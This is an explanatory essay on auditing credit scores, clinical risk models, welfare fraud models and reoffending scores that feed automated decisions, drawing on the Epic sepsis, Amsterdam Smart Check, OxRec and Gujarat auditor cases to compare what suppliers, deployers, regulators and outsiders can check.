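# Auditing the predictors and advice sources that feed automated decisions

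## What are predictors and advice sources, and how do they feed a decision?

An automated decision system is software that turns inputs into a decision or action with little or no human judgement in each case. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, recruiters to pick out candidates, and cloud operators to set how many machines to run. Often one of the inputs is a judgement that somebody else supplied, such as a credit score, a sales forecast or a ranking, and a bad one can spoil the decision even if the rest of the software works well. Auditing predictors and advice sources means checking those supplied judgements. Who should do the checking is an awkward question, because the organisation that makes the judgement, the organisation that acts on it and the person who bears the result are often three different parties.

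A predictor is a model that outputs a forecast, score or estimate. A decision rule, such as "refuse anyone who scores below 620", turns that output into an action. An advice source is anything that recommends an action or supplies a judgement to a decision system, such as a predictor, a language model, a human expert or a data vendor. The supplier is the organisation that builds or sells the advice, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions.

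Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, separate prediction from decision. A prediction function f takes the system's information about a person, X, and returns a prediction, Ŷ = f(X). A decision function d takes that prediction and returns a decision, D = d(Ŷ). In nearly all real cases d also depends on other things, although researchers often write as if f alone determined the decision. As they point out, different people, departments or companies are often responsible for prediction and decision, and much of the difficulty of auditing comes from that.

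### From payment record to refusal letter

A lender might buy a credit score from a supplier and refuse every applicant who scores below 620. The raw data are the applicant's past payments. *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (Cooper, 2023) explains that credit bureaus collect these records and sell them as credit reports. A scoring model, which is a mathematical formula, then turns the report into a number. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What is a credit score?* defines that number as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time.

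Suppose a supplier gives a lender a credit score of 604 for an applicant. The lender refuses the applicant only if its cutoff is higher than that, and another lender with a cutoff of 600 would approve the same person. In its SCHUFA judgment, on a German credit agency, the EU's highest court did not accept that the supplier's part ends with the score, though a supplier might well say that it does.

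The cutoff applied to a score can also change when the score itself does not. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, long required a minimum credit score of 620 in Desktop Underwriter, its software for assessing loans. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that this minimum would end for new loan files from 16 November 2025, and that Fannie Mae's own assessment of credit risk factors would determine eligibility instead. Lenders must still request a score for every borrower, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*.

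Under US rules, the lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant, and it must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on those rules, a lender that refused on the basis of a scoring system must give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. It may not leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. For example, it must list "age of automobile" if it was one, even where its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

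One accepted method of choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, then list the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. The lender needs factor-by-factor figures to do this. If it bought the score, the supplier may hold those figures, even though the lender has to explain the refusal. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the score it used and up to four key factors behind it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them). Disclosing those key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

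In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) call this kind of chain a decision pipeline and observe that people usually lose sight of the data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. The applicant learns little from the letter about the earlier steps, and the lender cannot tell from the score alone whether the payment records behind it are right. If someone enters a payment wrongly and nobody checks the credit report against what the applicant paid, the error can pass through the scoring model and the cutoff and lead to a mistaken refusal, even if every later step handles its input correctly.

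### A forecast that costs only its user

A firm that needs servers for a project of unknown length can rent them for 1 unit a day or buy them for 100. Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, and it is the running example in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that use fallible predictions. If the firm knew how long the project would last, it would pay the smaller of 100 and the number of days. Because it doesn't know, it buys a demand forecast. If the forecast is 200 days, the firm buys the servers on day one, and if the project then ends after five days, it has spent 100 when renting would have cost 5. If the forecast is 20 days and the project runs for 300, a firm that trusts the forecast throughout pays 300 in rent when buying would have cost 100.

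These mistakes are expensive, but the server firm that chose the forecaster bears the whole loss and can dismiss the forecaster, so it can decide for itself how much checking a forecast deserves. A borrower whom the lender wrongly refuses did not choose the supplier of the score, has no contract with it over the score, and cannot tell it to do better. The lender has only a weak incentive to demand better, since turning away a good borrower loses it some interest, while the borrower may lose a house. In lending, the people with most to gain from a check are therefore not the ones who would commission it. This difference affects nearly every question about auditing inputs, from who pays the auditor to whether a mathematical guarantee is enough.

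### Five ways an input goes wrong

An input may be out of date. The US government paused federal student loan payments for 43 months from the start of the pandemic, and missed payments stayed off credit reports for another year after payments resumed. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), from the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, estimated that by the end of that year 9.7 million borrowers had more than $250 billion of past-due student debt. Their credit scores reflected almost none of it. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), from the same blog, reported that 2.4 million of the newly delinquent borrowers had scores above 620 before reporting resumed in early 2025. Those with scores between 620 and 719 lost 140 points on average. (These are Equifax scores, and 620 on one supplier's scale need not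 mean the same as 620 on another's.) A few months earlier, a lender using our cutoff of 620 would have let most of these people through, even though the scoring formula could have been working exactly as intended.

An input can also predict the wrong quantity. A credit score predicts repayment, but a lender wants to know whether the loan will make money, which also depends on the interest rate, as Scantamburlo and colleagues note. In the simplest case, the lender lends 1 unit and gets back 1 + r with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the loan breaks even when p = 1/(1 + r). At 10% interest, the borrower must be at least 91% likely to repay; at 25% interest, 80% is enough. A cutoff that suits one loan is therefore wrong for the other, and testing the score's accuracy would not reveal this. The server firm has a similar problem. If it buys whenever the forecast is 100 days or more, it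 still makes the right decision when it forecasts 500 days and the truth is 300, but it wrongly decides not to buy when it forecasts 90 and the truth is 110.

A third fault is using a model on a population different from the one it was built on. A formula fitted to people with long borrowing histories has little data to use when the applicant has never borrowed. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) describes a separate route for such cases. When no borrower on a loan has a credit or instalment account on file, Fannie Mae's software can tell the lender to establish a "nontraditional" credit history. A deployer with no such route will still get a score, or a blank that its software treats as a low score.

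Interested parties sometimes shape the advice. The Australian competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel comparison site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, cites the case. People who understand a predictor may also manipulate its inputs. Zhao and colleagues remark that the predictor's error then depends on what people stand to gain and is no longer a fixed property of the model.

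The last fault, and the hardest for the lender to see, is that decisions change the data that later models learn from. Our lender refuses everyone below 620, so it never finds out which of them would have repaid. If the score undervalues some group, the refusals prevent the lender from collecting the evidence that would show it. The server firm mostly avoids this problem because it observes how long the project lasted whether it rented or bought.

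Human experts and language models count as advice sources because these faults are not limited to statistical models. A loan officer can rely on outdated knowledge or have a bonus that depends on approvals. US credit rules treat the officer's judgement as a component of the system. If an application lands in a grey band after scoring and an officer then refuses it, the CFPB commentary requires reasons from both the score and the officer's review. A language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends refusal plays the same role, but its output is free text, which somebody must convert into a number, ranking or category before a rule can use it. The probability the model assigns to its words also doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer is right, and an update can change its behaviour.

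### What an audit checks

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the standard that the world's national audit offices share, describes auditing as gathering and evaluating evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions conform to established criteria. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026)

A study of audits of DNA-analysis software uses a research definition that adds independence and the aim of holding someone to account. An audit, then, is a check of a stated claim against fixed criteria and evidence, by someone able to report an unwelcome result. A supplier's brochure is not an audit, and neither is a dashboard that nobody has the authority to act on.

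INTOSAI's standard also distinguishes between the auditor, the party responsible for what is being audited, and the intended users of the findings. For a bought score, the responsible party might be the supplier or the lender, and the users might be the lender, a regulator or the public, so an auditor has to settle those roles before starting. No audit gives absolute assurance, and a bad one can do harm by giving a system undeserved credibility, which critics call "audit washing".

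An audit can target the input, the decision rule or the outcomes, and the auditor learns something different from each. Suppose the supplier claims that 5 in 100 people who score 620 will default within two years. To audit the input, the auditor compares that claim with the default rate among borrowers who scored 620. To audit the decision rule, the auditor asks whether 620 is a defensible cutoff for this loan at this interest rate, and whether the lender applies it to everyone. To audit the outcomes, the auditor looks at who received loans, who did not, and what happened to them. A score can pass its audit and still feed a badly chosen rule, which is why Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision system and that calling a prediction "fair" by itself is misleading.

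Good overall outcomes can also hide problems at earlier stages. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports an audit by the firm Eticas of Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on an outside supplier's platform. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786, just under the 0.80 threshold used in the US as a warning sign. The auditors could not identify the cause because the supplier kept its matching logic private, the agency kept no record of its analysts' search terms, and the data did not include candidates' qualifications. The gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the platform or anyone else discriminated.

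Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57.3% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They borrow from aerospace the principle that system-level faults need system-level tests. A lender therefore cannot show that its lending process is sound by testing the score, or that the score is at fault just by counting refusals.

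### Two kinds of protection

Institutions can protect people from bad advice by checking it, through contracts, auditors, regulators and courts. A designer can also write the decision algorithm so that its losses stay under a proven limit however bad the advice is. The server firm could do this crudely by ignoring the forecast, renting for 99 days, and buying on day 100 if the project is still running. At worst it pays 199 when it could have paid 100, which is just under twice the minimum. The algorithms that Zhao and colleagues survey try to do better than this when the forecast is good (consistency) and still keep losses under some limit when it is worthless (robustness).

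Such a proof requires neither access to the supplier's model nor trust in the supplier's honesty, but it covers only the losses the designer counted. This is enough for the server firm, because its bill is the only harm. A lender, however, could cap its own losses from default and still refuse thousands of people who would have repaid, because it didn't count their losses.

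## What have checks of deployed predictors found?

A lender that buys a credit score often has little evidence of how well it predicts beyond the supplier's own figures. Hundreds of American hospitals were in the same position with the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018. Sepsis is an organ-damaging reaction to severe infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which its staff receive an alert.

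### A sepsis alarm tested on a hospital's own patients

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet for the model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the first independent check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, three years after the model's release. They compared its scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They didn't need Epic's code because the hospital held both the scores and the medical records.

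Wong and colleagues studied 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). They measured an AUC of 0.63 for the model. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of the stays with an alert (12%) involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays. Doctors had often caught the sepsis already, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

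The two sets of figures differ largely because each side defined success differently. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic had identified sepsis from hospital billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so when a doctor suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics, the score rose and the model appeared to have predicted something the doctor already knew. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. One of its members said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

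Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked the tool to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports both points. The objection to the threshold is weak because the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. It also cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The reduction in deaths is a separate claim from the tool's accuracy, since a mediocre alarm could still help if it makes staff look at patients sooner.

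Later checks found that results varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could not have predicted its own AUC from the fact sheet.

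Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the supplier's figures were about right. The first version, run silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

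False alarms remain a problem. When the researchers set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered it had sepsis. This required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so an alert could perform very differently at a hospital that copied another's threshold. The researchers also excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of care, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches about 42% of the total.

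By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Another widely used score had a fault that testing its accuracy against its own target could not reveal. American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that covered about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. The software accurately predicted future healthcare costs, but health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

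Cost doesn't reliably reflect need when people have unequal access to care. If two patients are equally ill but one sees a doctor half as often, that patient costs less, gets a lower score and is less likely to receive help. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern by race. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

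The researchers worked with an academic hospital that used the score, and its records let them compare each patient's score with both costs and illnesses. The software would have looked sound if they had only had data on costs. The manufacturer had national data that could have revealed the fault, but it had not made the comparison before the researchers contacted it. It then repeated their analysis on that data, confirmed the problem and worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost.

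### A welfare model whose bias changed direction

Amsterdam checked its Smart Check model for bias before using it. The model scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, so a wrong flag can hurt even an applicant who later receives the benefit. The city built the model itself, so it was both supplier and deployer. The model used 3,400 past investigations and 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality and age, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

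Amsterdam city staff first ran the welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the original model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch applicants, a relative difference of about 30%.

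A different measure shows the model doing worse on Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch. Both results are correct, and they differ because the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants but only 35% of Dutch ones. When groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation, a model generally cannot be equal on every measure, so the city had to choose. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm and that each group should bear an equal share of it.

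To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones; among cases that had not, it did the opposite. This almost removed the difference in wrong flags between the two groups. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection bodies approved the project. A council of welfare recipients and advocates opposed it and called on the city to stop. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and judged applications better than staff did.

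The 2023 pilot ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

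Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That could explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias reversed. The reversal may be partly due to chance, since 1,600 applications produce few wrong flags in each group. But the city could not rule out discrimination, and nobody had shown that the earlier correction would last.

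The journalists had asked for the city's records in January 2023 and received the code and documents immediately. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual cases, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The tests showed that parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, something the city had not checked. The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests correctly, though, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier data.

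After Amsterdam stopped using its model, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. The city's analysis had found that they, like the model, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' process but has postponed it several times.

### A published formula, copied wrongly

The Dutch probation service's reoffending score, OxRec, shows that a fault can also arise when a deployer implements a supplier's formula. Oxford University developed OxRec, which uses 13 facts about a person to estimate their probability of reoffending within two years and label the risk low, medium or high. Probation officers compare this with their own judgement, and the result appears in the advice they send to prosecutors and courts. The service introduced OxRec in 2018 and by 2023–2024 was using it about 43,500 times a year.

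In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate examined the service's code, its change history and the design documents. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) reports that the software had contained the same errors from the start. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, so it overstated the risk for people outside prison and understated it for prisoners. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the 0.571 in the published formula.

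The service had also changed the method. Its software treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. To avoid asking about ethnicity, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners whose data the developers had used had such a background. Such an average can be reasonable for estimating risk across a population, but it gives wrong answers about individuals.

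The inspectorate simulated the combined effect of these faults. For general reoffending, about 21% of cases received the wrong label (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high). For violent reoffending, about 6% did. The simulation ran through the possible combinations of answers, so the share among real defendants may differ.

The developers had validated OxRec on Dutch data before the probation service adopted it. They found an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and lowered everyone's predicted risk because the formula had overestimated it. This validation was useful, but it tested only the formula, so it could not reveal that the service's software computed something else. The formula was public, and checking the software against a few worked examples with known answers would have exposed the swap, but the error lasted seven years.

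Human review did not catch it either. Officers' conclusions agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, though the inspectorate could not tell how often officers would have reached the same conclusion without the tool. A training podcast had told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, which gave them little reason to question a strange result.

The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, aiming to bring it back after further repairs. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), nobody can now establish whether the errors changed the officers' advice or any court's decision. A representative of the service said it was possible but very unlikely that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences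 (DutchNews.nl, 2026), but there is little evidence for "very unlikely" because the advice can't be reconstructed.

### Which faults could the supplier have found?

| Predictor | Main fault | Who found it | Access they had | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Weak prediction before treatment, many false alarms | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Scores and patient records | Published three years after release |
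| Health-needs score | Cost stood in for illness | Outside researchers working with a hospital | Scores, costs and health records | When already in wide use |
| Smart Check | Bias changed direction, too many flags | The city, then journalists | City: everything; journalists: code, documents and totals | Before and during the pilot |
| OxRec | Swapped formulas, wrong weight | Government inspectorate | Code, change history and design documents | Seven years after introduction |

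The manufacturer of the health-needs score could have found the score's flaw on its own, because it had chosen the target and had data on illness. Epic could have questioned its use of billing codes and antibiotic orders before selling the model. But it could not have known from its own test sites how the model would perform in a hospital with unusually many cancer patients. Although Epic described the second version's average performance fairly, that version still needs a different alert threshold in each hospital.

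Oxford's researchers could have found the OxRec swap only by testing the probation service's software. Amsterdam had all the access an auditor could want, but it learned of the reversed bias only from live applications. Even after an honest test by the supplier, therefore, the deployer must confirm that its software runs the right formula and compare the predictions with outcomes in its own population. The deployer is often badly placed to do the other checks. For example, a hospital that looked only at its own false alarms might never discover that the supplier had trained the model on poor labels.

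### Faults that nobody looked for

We cannot tell from these four cases how often deployed predictors are faulty. Researchers and journalists tend to examine systems they already suspect, and a check that finds nothing wrong is less likely to become news. Both tendencies would make predictors look worse in the published record than they are on average. But many predictors have never been checked. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Outside the few places that require checks, such as New York City for hiring tools, a fault may go unnoticed because nobody is required to look for it.

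Even for the Epic models, the published evidence covers a small part of their use. TechTarget describes a review by Northwell Health researchers that found 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. In the review, the sepsis model's AUC averaged 0.65, close to Michigan's original result. But hundreds of hospitals use the sepsis model, and some of the other evidence is in what the Michigan researchers called confidential performance documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

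A check can also miss errors among the cases it does cover. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it missed anyone whose sepsis went untreated. It also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. But a hospital usually finds out that a patient has sepsis whether or not there was an alert, so the Michigan researchers could count the missed cases. Our lender learns nothing more about the people it refuses, so it cannot count how many it refused by mistake.

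## Who should carry out the audit?

People wrongly refused a loan need someone to audit the credit-scoring system the lender used. The auditor could be the system's supplier, its deployer (here, the lender), an independent firm that one of them pays, a regulator, a public audit office, or outside researchers or journalists. These auditors differ in what they can see, how well they understand it, what they gain by reporting a fault, and whether they can make anyone fix it.

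The usual labels for auditors are a poor guide to these differences because their definitions vary. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems in fields such as finance and healthcare, defines a first-party audit as a company's check of its own product, a second-party audit as a check by or for a customer, and a third-party audit as a check by an ostensibly independent party engaged for the purpose. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, counts any paid contractor as second-party and reserves "third-party" for people with no contract with the company. A supplier that hires an auditor can therefore pick whichever term sounds better. It is more useful to ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and who decides whether the public sees the result.

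| Auditor | Access | Skill | Incentive | Power to force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Code, training data and design choices, but few deployers' outcomes | Knows the model best | Sells more if the result is good | Can repair or withdraw the model |
| Deployer | Scores, decisions and the outcomes of people it accepted | Knows its own population, often weak on modelling | Bears its own losses but not those of people it wrongly refuses | Can change the cutoff or stop buying |
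| Paid independent firm | Whatever the contract allows | Specialist | Wants the client to hire it again | None beyond its report |
| Regulator | Can often demand records | Often short of technical staff | Public duty, within a budget | Fines and orders |
| Public audit office | Government records | Strong on procedure, less so on models | Independent of the body it examines | Recommends and publishes |
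| Researchers and journalists | What others give them or what they can collect | Ranges from slight to excellent | Gain from finding a fault | Publicity, sometimes lawsuits |

### The case for and against each

A supplier that finds a fault can repair it for every customer at once. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case became public in 2018, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues point out that companies rarely disclose what their own auditors find or whether they acted on it. Companies can also overrule their employees. Raji and colleagues say that Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticisms of large language models that later became central to its products.

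The deployer has the local evidence, as the University of Michigan's hospital did for the Epic sepsis model. A large bank also has staff whose job is to subject the models it buys to "effective challenge". But a small lender may have no statistician, and even a large lender has little reason to look for good applicants it rejected.

An independent firm has skills that most deployers lack, but the terms of its contract can undo much of the benefit. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, hired academics who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their full method and results. Other researchers still objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study, several of its employees were co-authors, and it was marketing the work as a "third-party audit". HireVue, another screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documents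 and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue required people to accept a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. The pymetrics audit was better because outsiders could at least read it and judge for themselves.

Regulators can demand access to code and records that a contractor would have to request. The Dutch justice inspectorate found the errors in the OxRec reoffending score because it could read the code and its change history. Regulators' main weakness is usually a lack of skill and staff. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested face recognition software but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers published their own audit in 2018, NIST found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified,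 according to Raji and colleagues.

A public audit office is harder to pressure, but it mostly examines public bodies and cannot order them to do anything. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, who heads the state's audit office, called New York City agencies' approach to governing AI "incomplete and ad hoc". Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the resulting recommendations. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. The city council had meanwhile ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. In August the city said it had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing more about the office's work. An audit office would reach our lender only indirectly, by examining the regulator that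 supervises it.

Researchers and journalists have the best record of finding faults that suppliers missed or kept quiet about. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, showed that a reoffending score sold to American courts wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones. Outsiders have no client to please, but they depend on goodwill or a records law for their data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data access and disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor among the common obstacles. Outsiders also tend to choose targets that will make a striking story, so they can't be relied on to check every lender every year.

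### Audit the model once and its use many times

Some of this work needs to be done only once per model. Suppose examining a credit score's code, training data and target costs F, and testing the score on one lender's borrowers costs c. If n lenders each pay for both, they spend n(F + c) in total. If one auditor examines the model at the supplier and each lender tests it on its own borrowers, the total is F + nc, which saves (n − 1)F. With 50 lenders, F at $100,000 and c at $10,000, the total falls from $5.5 million to $600,000. A supplier is also more likely to open its code to one auditor than to fifty.

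A local test is still necessary because accuracy depends on the population. An auditor at Epic's offices could not have determined which alert threshold each hospital needed. An auditor at the supplier can establish what the model predicts, whether the training labels are sound and which people the supplier tested it on. The deployer, or an auditor working there, has to check the software, the local outcomes and the threshold.

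When an audit is divided, each side may assume the other has done the awkward part. This happened with OxRec, where Oxford's researchers validated the formula but nobody checked the probation service's copy. A rule that splits an audit therefore needs to name who checks the connection between the two parts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms. The problem is smaller there because the company that builds a ranking system usually also runs it.

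### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Every four-person audit team needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

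Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with these features:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
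- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the check. They found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 84%, so roughly 29% of all readings were falsely reported as compliant. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the re-measurements. The auditors evidently chose numbers that would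 pass without looking too good.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported a reading as compliant 18 percentage points less often when the central fund paid it. The improvement was therefore not simply a result of better auditors joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues suggest this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the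 limit had little reason to act. Part of the average effect also comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell whether random assignment would work without re-checks, or whether central payment would work without either. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

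The incentive, at least, surely carries over to audits of credit scores, since an audit firm that gives a supplier bad news risks losing the supplier's business, just as a Gujarati auditor did. Professional rules may not be enough to prevent false reports, because 29% of readings were false even though certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion were all in place.

Re-checking an audit works less well for a credit score than for chimney emissions. A second team can sample a chimney a few days later and get a comparable reading. A second auditor can recompute a score's error rates from the same loan records, which would catch an invented figure but not a lender that left awkward records out of the file. Fresh evidence takes longer to collect, because a claim about defaults within two years takes two years to test.

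The effect on pollution may be the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator enforced numerical limits, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. An honest audit of a credit score lacks comparable backing unless a law or contract sets a limit on error.

The reform also did not solve the problem of plants that submitted no audit, since better auditors cannot help if a plant never hires one. In each year, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group did not submit an audit, and these plants usually claimed that the requirement did not apply to them.

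### New York City's bias audits

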